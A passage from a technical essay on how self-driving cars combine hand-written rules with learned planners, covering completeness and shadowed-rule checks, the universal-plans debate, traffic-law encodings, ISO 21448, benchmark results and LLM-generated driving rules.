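China's national standard GB 44721:2026 sets a more explicit order, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Level 3 car may ask its driver to take over, and if the driver fails to do so, the car should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This order is reasonable when a driver is unresponsive but would be a poor rule after a collision. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, so the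 same order would have sent that car to the roadside with the pedestrian underneath.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include post-crash behaviour, remote assistance and interactions with emergency crews. The agency is accepting comments until at least 31 July 2027.

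## Checking that every case is covered

A programmer has to think of a railway crossing, a dark traffic light or a flooded lane before the car meets one, so a test that proved a rule list covers every case would be valuable. Such tests exist, but "covers every case" can mean either that the program always returns an action or that the action is always adequate. A default rule guarantees an action but is no evidence that the action is adequate. For example, the six-rule car's program still returns an action on every planning cycle while the car drives into half a metre of water.

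### Nilsson's definitions

Nilsson defined completeness for his teleo-reactive sequences. If $K_1$ to $K_m$ are the conditions in the list, the sequence is complete if

$$K_1 \lor K_2 \lor \dots \lor K_m$$

is a tautology, which is a statement that is true whatever the facts are. In other words, at least one guard is true in every state, which an unguarded last rule guarantees. "If the radio is on, brake fully; otherwise, accelerate" is a complete driving program.

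Nilsson also requires that each action below the top rule normally bring about the condition of some higher rule. He calls this the regression property, and he calls a sequence that meets both requirements universal. One of his programs makes a robot pick up a bar. Its last rule, which has no condition, is "rotate", and the rule above it applies when the robot is facing a spot from which it can approach the bar. If the robot keeps rotating, it will eventually face such a spot, so an engineer can check that the default action is adequate.

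The six-rule program is complete but doesn't have the regression property, because its top condition is a danger, not a goal. A driving list needs almost the opposite property: no rule should take the car into a state that the rules above it can't get it out of. Rule 1 works for stationary obstacles only up to 86 km/h, so the default rule meets this requirement where the speed limit is 80 km/h but not where it is 100 km/h, even though the program passes a completeness check on both roads.

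### What the default's one combination contains

The six-rule program uses its default in only one of the 32 combinations of true and false guards, when all five are false. A program with ten guards would use its default in only one of 1,024. But the default would still control most ordinary driving, because all ten guards are false on an empty road, and it would also control every danger for which the program has no fact.

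Counting facts is more informative than counting guards. Rule 2 depends on two facts (whether there is a red light and whether there is a stop sign), and rule 5 depends on two more (whether the lane is blocked and whether the next lane is clear). The other three guards depend on one fact each, which makes seven facts and 128 combinations.

| Rule | Combinations of guards | Combinations of facts |
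|---|---|---|
| 1. Brake fully | 16 | 64 |
| 2. Stop at the line | 8 | 48 |
| 3. Yield | 4 | 8 |
| 4. Follow | 2 | 4 |
| 5. Change lane | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Keep the lane | 1 | 3 |

The default now covers three combinations. In two of them, the car's lane is free and the next lane is either clear or occupied. In the third, the car's lane is blocked and the next lane is occupied, as with the parked van and the bus alongside. An engineer who wrote out these three combinations would notice the missing rule. Counting guards hides the missing rule because rule 5's guard is false both when the car doesn't need to change lanes and when it has no room to.

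If the engineer adds "the lane is flooded" as an eighth fact, the number of combinations rises from 128 to 256. The default action applies to six of them, and in three of those the car is heading for water. The table of 128 doesn't show that this fact is missing, so someone has to think of floods before it can be added.

### Gaps, overlaps and shadowed rules

For longer programs, a computer can search for such faults. The following invented list, which controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, has three:

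1. If the gap is under 10 metres, brake gently.
2. If the gap is over 10 metres and under 30, match the other vehicle's speed.
3. If the gap is under 5 metres, brake fully.
4. Otherwise, drive at the speed limit.

The checker looks for gaps by leaving out the default and searching for states in which no guard is true. It finds distances of 30 metres or more, which the programmer intended to leave to the default, and a distance of exactly 10 metres, which the programmer left uncovered by mistake. If the sensors report whole metres, the car speeds up whenever it is 10 metres behind another vehicle.

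To find overlaps, the checker looks for states in which two guards are true and their actions differ. Rules 1 and 3 overlap at every distance under 5 metres.

Rule 3 is also a shadowed rule, one that can never act because rules above it always act first. A rule with guard $G_k$ is shadowed if

$$G_k \Rightarrow G_1 \lor \dots \lor G_{k-1}.$$

Every distance under 5 metres is also under 10, so rule 1 always acts and the car never brakes fully. Swapping rules 1 and 3 corrects this.

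Several rules can together shadow a later one. If a list starts with "under 20 metres, slow down" and "over 15 metres, keep the same speed", a third rule about leaving extra room behind buses never acts, because the first two together cover every distance. An engineer who compares the rules only in pairs will miss this, since neither of the first two covers every bus on its own. The six-rule program has no shadowed rules, since every rule in the table above has at least one combination.

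The checker also has to handle arithmetic. If it treats "under 10", "over 10 and under 30" and "under 5" as three unrelated yes/no conditions, it reports an impossible overlap between rules 1 and 2 and fails to report that rule 3 is shadowed.

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published checks of this kind in 1996 for software requirements, the documents that specify what a program must do. They tried them on the requirements for TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on this work, defines requirements as complete if they specify a response to every possible input and sequence of inputs, and as consistent if they contain no conflicts and don't leave the choice between two responses to chance. The checking mostly involves working out whether large Boolean expressions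 are always true.

This standard is stricter than Nilsson's because it refers to sequences. When traffic hides a police officer who has just signalled stop, the current input shows a clear junction, and only the earlier input shows that the car should wait.

An ordered list with a default always passes both tests, because the default ensures that every input gets a response and first-match order selects a single response when rules conflict. The tests are therefore useful only if an engineer runs them on the rules without their order and default. In the two-line reconstruction of the school-bus failure, they would then show that "move on" and "stay stopped" overlap. They would also report many harmless overlaps. Any two guards in the six-rule program can be true together, so the checker would report all ten pairs, and a person would have to decide which rule should take priority in each.

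Checklists can help with facts that are missing altogether. In the mid-1980s Leveson and her colleagues drew up 26 formal criteria for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements in systems that control physical processes. Leveson reports in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* that trials on American and Japanese spacecraft supported the criteria's usefulness, and that engineers use them as checklists on real systems. For the six-rule program, a useful question would be what the car does if the camera sends nothing for half a second. The original list was itself incomplete, and it later grew to more than 60 criteria.

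### The compulsory else

MISRA C, a set of guidelines for C code that began in the car industry, requires a chain of `if` and `else if` statements to end with an `else`. If no action is needed there, the programmer should write a comment instead. A tool can check for the `else` automatically, and having to write it makes the programmer consider the remaining cases. But the tool can't check whether the `else` handles those cases correctly. A C version of the six-rule program would pass, because it ends with an `else` that keeps the car in its lane at the speed limit.

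The last rule would reveal more if ordinary driving had a rule of its own:

- Rule 6: if the lane is not blocked, keep the lane at the speed limit.
- Rule 7: otherwise, slow down, stop behind the obstacle and record the event.

Rule 6 now covers two of the default's three combinations of facts, those with a free lane, and rule 7 covers the third, the van with the bus alongside. From each record, the engineers can identify a case for which they had written no specific rule. A flooded lane still falls under rule 6, because water doesn't count as blocking the lane.

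### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, researchers argued about whether a robot could have a response ready for every situation. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a "universal plan" that compactly represents every ordinary plan. The robot chooses its next action based on what has actually happened, so the plan still works if someone sabotages the robot's progress.

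Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, defined a universal plan as any function that assigns an action to every possible situation, and objected that it would be too large. A robot with $n$ yes/no sensors can be in $2^n$ situations, which is more than a billion for 30 sensors. A plan doesn't need a separate line for each, so Ginsberg counted electronic circuits instead. If a robot has $a$ actions, which it can combine freely, there are

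$$(2^a)^{2^n}$$

universal plans, but at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ different circuits with $g$ logic gates. For there to be a circuit for every plan, $g$ has to be on the order of $2^n$. Most universal plans therefore have no short description. Approximating the action doesn't help, because even a circuit that only decides whether to act needs about $2^n$ gates.

The six-rule program shows how strong this argument is. There are $6^{32}$ ways, or about $8 \times 10^{24}$, to assign one of six actions to each of the 32 combinations. An ordered list that uses each of the five guards once, in any order and with any actions, can produce at most $120 \times 6^6$ of these, or 5.6 million. Such a list can't express almost all of the possible ways of driving, but most of those it misses are nonsense, such as braking only when the road is empty. The argument is a problem for rule lists only if sensible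 driving is as irregular as a table filled in at random.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, disagreed, pointing out that the same argument would prove vision and business data processing impossible. Real tasks have structure, because many inputs never occur and many differences between the others don't matter.

Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 possible arrangements. In one day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the problem, copying any stack it is shown. With 45 blocks there are about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a decision circuit of 152 gates. It keeps track of only a few marked places in the scene. If other blocks are on top of one it needs, it puts them on the table, whatever they are.

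Blockhead also relies heavily on a vision system, which Chapman admits was unrealistic because it read the simulator's own data about the blocks. Ginsberg had already criticised an earlier solution by Nilsson on similar grounds, since its sensors reported how much of "fruitcake" the robot had built. The six-rule program is short because it, too, relies heavily on perception software. "The next lane is clear" is a single yes/no fact in the program, but the perception software has to find every motorcycle in that lane before it can supply that fact.

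Chapman's reply is convincing for blocks, because he knew in advance which differences mattered. Driving rules depend on similar simplifications. "The lane is blocked" sensibly covers a parked van, a skip and a fallen tree, since the car has to avoid all three. But simplifying to keep the list short also leaves out the flood. Chapman concedes that Pengi, an earlier program he designed with Phil Agre, could not recognise certain kinds of novel situation, though he saw this as a limit of that program rather than of the approach.

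The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as stored reactions to classes of situations, which use more memory but save time when the robot has to act. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished such stores, which cover only some situations, from plans meant to cover all of them. In his original article, Ginsberg had also accepted that a designer can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and perhaps even the vaguely likely ones. When something less likely happens, the robot must either make a new plan or remain limited by its designer's decisions.

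The programmer must also choose what a default rule does. If it keeps the car in its lane, the car is limited to what the programmer foresaw. The rule could instead start a search for a safe path or call a remote assistant, as long as the software can detect that the situation is unusual.

Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, found that neither side had settled the question rigorously, and proved a general limit. They showed that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, quick to consult and certain to reach the goal whenever it can be reached. The proof assumes something about hard computing problems that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The task becomes easy if either size or speed doesn't matter, since a gigantic table is quick to consult and an ordinary planner is small, though it may take a very long time.

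Their framework also lets a plan report that it can't handle a situation. A plan that always gives this report is small and fast but useless. The theorem rules out a general method that would always produce a short, fast and complete list. It concerns the worst cases as problems grow larger, so it doesn't establish that driving needs a huge table.

### Can traffic law supply the missing rules?

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. Their program, RoTRA, advises the car but doesn't drive it. The car's software sends RoTRA its information about the road and its planned actions, and RoTRA returns every action that applies, labelled "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. A query about a red light took about a thousandth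 of a second.

The two totals are close by coincidence. Collenette and colleagues left out rules that don't concern a self-driving car, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. They also split others, such as the rule on headlights and fog lights, which became one rule for poor visibility and another for clear visibility.

The Code does fill some gaps. Under its rule 176, drivers should treat a junction where the traffic lights aren't working as unmarked and proceed with great care. The guard of rule 2 in the six-rule program misses this case.

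A car programmed with only the legal duties would drive badly. In a simple simulation, Collenette and colleagues compared a car that followed all of RoTRA's advice with one that obeyed only the "must" rules. The second car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. This was legal in a narrow sense, but the researchers would have failed the car in a driving test.

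The programmer also still has to rank the rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed an implied order in the Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. RoTRA doesn't include this order or check whether its recommendations conflict, leaving both tasks to the car.

RoTRA's advice to a simulated car that had just left fog included switching off its fog lights and three general duties: to consider other road users, to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously. These duties are the law's default rule, since they apply in situations that no specific rule mentions, such as a flooded lane. They are always appropriate but don't specify an action, and Collenette and colleagues didn't try to define "considerate" for a machine. The six-rule program's default always specifies an action, but that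 action may be inappropriate.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, had the same difficulty with a much smaller part of the Code, rules 170 to 183 on junctions. They used Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog, so that people and cars could work from the same text. The Code uses phrases such as "take extra care" and "look around", which people understand but a program may not. Sartor and colleagues expect to need extra common-sense rules for some of these phrases.

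Rule 171, for example, requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a "safe gap in the traffic". Suppose the car has to travel 12.5 metres to clear the junction and accelerates at 2 m/s². This takes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 12.5}{2}} = 3.5 \text{ seconds},$$

during which a car on the main road at 15 m/s travels 53 metres. With a margin of 2 seconds, the gap has to be 83 metres. Rule 171 contains neither the acceleration nor the margin, so the programmer has to choose them, and a cautious programmer and a hurried one could both claim to have implemented it.

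### Hazards that nobody has thought of

An international standard, ISO 21448, deals with the cases that remain. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning harm that can occur even though nothing has broken. The six-rule car in the flood is an example, because its sensors, computer and brakes all work as designed. The standard, which dates from 2022, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For the six-rule program, the four groups might look like this:

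| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a slower van ahead | a parked van with a bus alongside |
| Unknown | a strangely shaped lorry that the car follows correctly | a flooded lane, before anyone has thought of floods |

Engineers can deal with a known hazard by changing the software or narrowing the operating limits. They have to look for unknown hazards, for instance in road tests and varied simulations, and can then deal with the ones they find in the same way. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, rather than proof that no unknown hazards are left, which nobody could provide. A tautology checker can't confirm that the risk is low enough.

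Statistics can give a rough estimate of how often new hazards will still appear. If a fleet drives 10 million kilometres without meeting a new hazard, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 per 10 million kilometres. At that upper limit, a fleet that covers 2 million kilometres a week would meet a new hazard about every 12 days.

When the fleet keeps finding unusual scenes, engineers can use Good–Turing estimation to predict what share of the next ones will be of a type that nobody has recorded. They divide the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of unusual scenes. If the records contain 400 such scenes, including 40 types that occurred only once, the estimate is about one in ten.

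Both estimates apply only if the car keeps driving in similar conditions. A fleet that collected its records in dry Phoenix has to start counting again when it moves to San Antonio, where the roads flood.

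## Hand-written rules around learned driving software

A team that writes driving rules by hand has to find each new hazard and write a rule for it. A learned planner has no list of rules to complete, and it copes with many situations that a list would miss. But it also returns an action in situations it can't handle, and it has no explicit default action that an engineer could inspect.

### An answer for every input

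Suppose a network scores each of the six actions in the six-rule program, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Some action always scores highest, so the network, like a list with a default rule, returns an action in every situation. An engineer can read the list's default rule and make it record every event that reaches it. But the network processes an ordinary street and a flooded one with the same multiplications and additions, and its output for the flooded street looks like any other output.

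Many networks also turn their scores into probabilities, and a low probability could serve as a warning, though not a reliable one. Take a tiny network that chooses between driving on and slowing down according to the smoothness $s$ of the road, where rubble is 0 and new asphalt is 2. It has learned to drive on with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(s-1)}},$$

which is 12% on rubble and 88% on new asphalt. Still water is smoother than any road in the training data. If its smoothness is 4, the probability is 99.8%, higher than for any real road. A large network with many inputs may do better, but ordinary training doesn't force its confidence to fall when the input is unfamiliar.

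Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "Critic", a separate AI system that searches driving records for poor behaviour. The Critic partly replaces the record that a default rule could keep. However, it can flag a case only after the car has driven through it, and only if the behaviour is classified as poor by the Critic, which Waymo builds from the same underlying model as the planner.

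### What learning adds, and where it runs out

The six-rule car drives at the parked van because nobody wrote a rule for waiting. A network trained on thousands of drivers who slowed down behind delivery vans, some with a bus alongside and some with a cyclist, will probably also slow down for a skip with a tram alongside, without anyone having to list that combination. Waymo makes a similar argument about its software as a whole. It began with specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and green lights, found the resulting system unmaintainable at scale, and moved to fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant.

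A learned model can also supply facts that a programmer left out. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a burning vehicle with clear lanes beside it. In the six-rule program, rule 5 would steer past the fire. Waymo's software includes a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

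NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for self-driving cars, makes a stronger claim for its Alpamayo models. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that they can handle rare events they were not trained on by breaking the scene into smaller steps and reasoning through the possible actions. This should help when part of the scene is visibly dangerous, such as a fire. It may help less on a flooded road, where rain, a lane and a flat, shiny surface all look ordinary and don't show how deep the water is.

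The main argument against relying on a network alone is that its errors are hard to predict and the car can't undo them. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a driving error can't be reset. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, but they did not meet its safety bar. The article gives no figures from those trials, and it notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour its head start over Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are developing end-to-end systems.

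Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that real systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. If the error rate falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, then halving it takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, which is twice as much when $\alpha$ is 1 and 1,024 times as much when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Both work for Mobileye, which sells a design that combines learning with fixed rules, so they have an interest in this conclusion too.

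### The nuPlan experiments

In 2023, hand-written planners beat learned ones on a large public benchmark. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Their starting point was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that sets the car's acceleration:

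$$a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. The engineer chooses the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. With $a = 1$ m/s², $\delta = 4$, a target speed of 15 m/s and a desired gap of 20 metres, a car doing 12 m/s speeds up at 0.34 m/s² when the gap is 40 metres and slows at 0.41 m/s² when it is 20 metres. One expression covers both speed keeping and car following, so neither needs precedence.

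The improved planner, PDM-Closed, applies this formula with five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 proposals. It predicts that everyone else will keep their present speed and direction, simulates each proposal, and selects the one that scores best for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. If it predicts a collision within 2 seconds even with the best proposal, it brakes in an emergency stop instead. This emergency brake is rule 1 of the six-rule program, except that its guard checks the planned movement instead of the current distance and speed.

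| Planner | Type | Driving score | Forecasting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | hand-written | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | hand-written with a learned part | 92 | 84 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100. For the driving score, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds among cars that react to it. The forecasting score measures how closely the planner's predictions match what the recorded human driver did. The learned planners forecast well but drove worse, partly because small errors accumulate when the planner's own output controls the car.

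PDM-Hybrid's network doesn't affect the driving, because it adjusts only the part of the plan more than 2 seconds ahead, and the simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds. An earlier version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which rewarded both kinds of score.

The test also suited PDM-Closed. The planner's scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's, and the simulator supplied the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so there were no perception errors. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners in rarer situations, including jaywalkers and parked cars that the planner had to overtake. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, which was still the best result. The score of PDM-Open, a purely learned planner by Dauner and colleagues, fell from 54 to 25, so both planners lost a little over half of their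 score.

PDM-Closed got past a parked car in only one of ten overtaking scenarios, the one with no oncoming traffic. It can only choose from its own proposals, which all lie within a metre of the lane's centre line, and this is probably why it failed in the other nine. It also did worse with jaywalkers than plain IDM, because it looked only 2 seconds ahead when it compared speeds.

These results don't show how the planners of 2026 compare, because the learned ones have changed a great deal since. Most of the more recent evidence on combined designs comes from developers, who describe what they have built but don't publish how the same car drives without the rules.

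### One check, step by step

In the common combination, a learned planner proposes a path with speeds, and a short list of rules accepts, changes or replaces it. A diagram by NVIDIA (2025) shows the layout. An end-to-end model and a conventional set of modules both receive the sensor data. After checks labelled "safety guardrails" and "anomalies and uncertainty", the car's controls receive either a validated plan from the model or a fallback plan. The diagram contains no thresholds and no rule order, so the following list is an invention:

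1. If the network has sent no plan for 0.2 seconds, use the fallback plan.
2. If the plan comes within half a metre of an object's predicted position in the next 4 seconds, use the fallback plan.
3. If the scene is unlike the training data, use the fallback plan.
4. If the plan exceeds the speed limit, lower its speeds to the limit.
5. Otherwise, accept the plan.

The fallback plan is to stop in the lane, braking as hard as the nearest obstacle requires.

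Suppose the limit is 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and the car is doing 15 m/s when a person steps out 20 metres ahead. The network fails to detect her and produces a plan to keep driving. The plan is recent, so the guard of rule 1 is false. The checking software has detected her and predicts that the car will hit her if it follows the plan, so rule 2 discards the plan. The car then follows the fallback plan, brakes fully and stops 5.9 metres short of her, as it did when braking was the first rule of the driving program.

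If rule 4 were above rule 2, a plan that was both too fast and aimed at the person would be slowed down and sent straight to the controls. The order in the list is not safe either. Suppose a plan takes the car 50 metres across a junction at an average of 20 m/s. The car is clear after 2.5 seconds, and a lorry arrives after 2.8. Rule 2 does not apply because the plan has no collision, so rule 4 lowers the speed to 16.7 m/s. The car now needs 3 seconds and hits the lorry. The programmer has to send every changed plan through the list again, because the change can make another guard true.

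Rule 5 is a permissive default. In front of a flooded lane, the network's plan is recent, water doesn't count as an object, and the plan obeys the speed limit, so only rule 3 can keep the check from accepting the plan. If rule 3's guard relies on the network's own confidence, which was 99.8% in the smooth-road example, the check accepts a plan to drive into the water.

A check can also make a good planner worse. If the list included "if the plan crosses a double line, use the fallback plan", that check would reject the swerve around the concrete block, and the car would brake and hit the block at 8.9 m/s.

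How much safety a check adds depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the planner. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and the check misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the check's errors are independent of the planner's, one plan in a million is dangerous and gets through. If half of the dangerous plans come from a perception error that the check shares, the check misses all of those, and about one plan in 20,000 is dangerous and gets through.

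### What NVIDIA, Mobileye and Waymo describe

NVIDIA gives the most explicit account of hand-written rules running alongside a neural network. Kani describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system with a parallel "classical safety stack" that has redundancy in both sensing and planning, which should reduce perception errors shared by the two systems. NVIDIA later described the guardrails in its safety software as "deterministic, rule-based functions". The layer that provides them includes automatic emergency braking.

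At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that an evaluator returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low, as TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports. The simpler system therefore receives the strangest scenes, which its programmers are least likely to have written rules for. If it then kept the lane at the speed limit, as the six-rule program does, the switch would achieve nothing. Slowing down or stopping is usually a better fallback, but NVIDIA doesn't specify what its fallback system does.

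Mobileye's rules are more precise. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical definition of safe driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic, defines an RSS rule as a safety condition paired with a "proper response" that keeps the car safe if the response begins while the condition still holds. The pair resembles a guard and an action, except that the car acts when the condition is about to fail.

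For car following, the condition is a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

The rear car, at speed $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b$ or more. The front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes at $B$ at most. If the calculated distance is negative, the minimum is zero. For two cars at 15 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ m/s², the minimum is 25.7 metres. If the cars are only 10 metres apart at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so there is no time to collision and rule 1 of the six-rule program does nothing. The RSS car brakes and, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, keeps braking until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped.

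The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term of the formula disappears and the rear car needs 39.8 metres.

Four other RSS rules cover reckless cut-ins, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable crashes. The last requires the car to avoid a crash, even by breaking a traffic rule, if it can do so without causing another crash. That rule would permit the swerve around the concrete block, but none of the five rules mentions water.

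Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes how the company combines RSS with learned components. It treats the safety principles in RSS as rules that don't have to be learned. An engineer can check the RSS formula on paper, but the distances and speeds in it still come from perception software.

Waymo's planner is a generative model that produces trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies them before the car follows them. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer "a hard backstop" that checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also said the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a list of hand-written rules. Waymo hasn't published the order of the checks or what the car does when the layer rejects a plan.

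A check of this kind needs facts such as the positions of objects and lanes. Waymo's model outputs these alongside its internal numerical representations, which a person can't read. The component that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so an error in that component might affect both the plan and the check.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model could also write the rules in advance, so that the car runs ordinary code and an engineer can read it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, tried this in highway-env, a simulator of motorway traffic. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini three roles:

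- The Planner receives a description of the road and a driving style, and writes tactics in English, each with a condition and a priority.
- The Coder turns the tactics into a Python function that returns one action.
- After a collision, the Summarizer reads the recorded movements, decides whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and suggests a correction.

The cycle then repeats, producing a decision tree in which each test leads to another test or to an action. In one of its tactics, when the car ahead is too close and the gap is closing fast, the self-driving car changes lane if there is room and otherwise slows down. A sentence in the prompt for a conservative style reverses this rule order, so that keeping speed or slowing down comes first, changing lane second and speeding up last.

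Zeng and colleagues compared ADRD with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method trained for 90,000 steps, and DiLu, which uses a language model to make every decision. The table shows the average number of seconds each drove safely over 20 random scenarios per level.

| Traffic | PPO | DiLu | ADRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 10.90 | 23.00 | 25.15 |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 8.60 | 16.00 | 16.75 |
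| 6 lanes, density 3.0 | 5.50 | 10.10 | 13.55 |

ADRD's lead over DiLu is small in the first two rows, and with 20 scenarios and no measure of spread it could be chance. ADRD's code is clearly faster, taking less than a millionth of a second per decision. DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel at least 240 metres. PPO used a small two-layer network, which does not represent well the learned planners that companies use. Even the best program drove safely for less than 14 seconds on average in the densest traffic.

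The simulator allows five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, change lane left and change lane right. Slowing down lowers the car's speed by one step on a scale from 20 to 40 m/s, and has no effect at 20. The Planner's prompt includes the sentence "It's impossible to brake in this scenario." The tree therefore can't include the usual top rule, "if a collision is imminent, brake fully".

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, a stationary lorry is 90 metres ahead and the lanes on both sides are occupied. Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in 56 metres. With ADRD's actions, it slows to 20 m/s in about two seconds and hits the lorry at that speed. To prevent this, an engineer would have to add a braking action to the simulator and then place a braking rule above the tree, where later revisions by the model could not move it.

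The generated code is also sometimes hard to read. With an aggressive style and a traffic density of 1.25, the tree had 65 nodes and a depth of 34, so it must have been close to one long if/else chain. To understand an action near the bottom, a reader has to keep track of about 30 earlier conditions. The tests for gaps and shadowed rules could check such code after every revision. Zeng and colleagues' cycle instead relies on collisions to reveal mistakes, so it doesn't correct for hazards that the simulator never produces.
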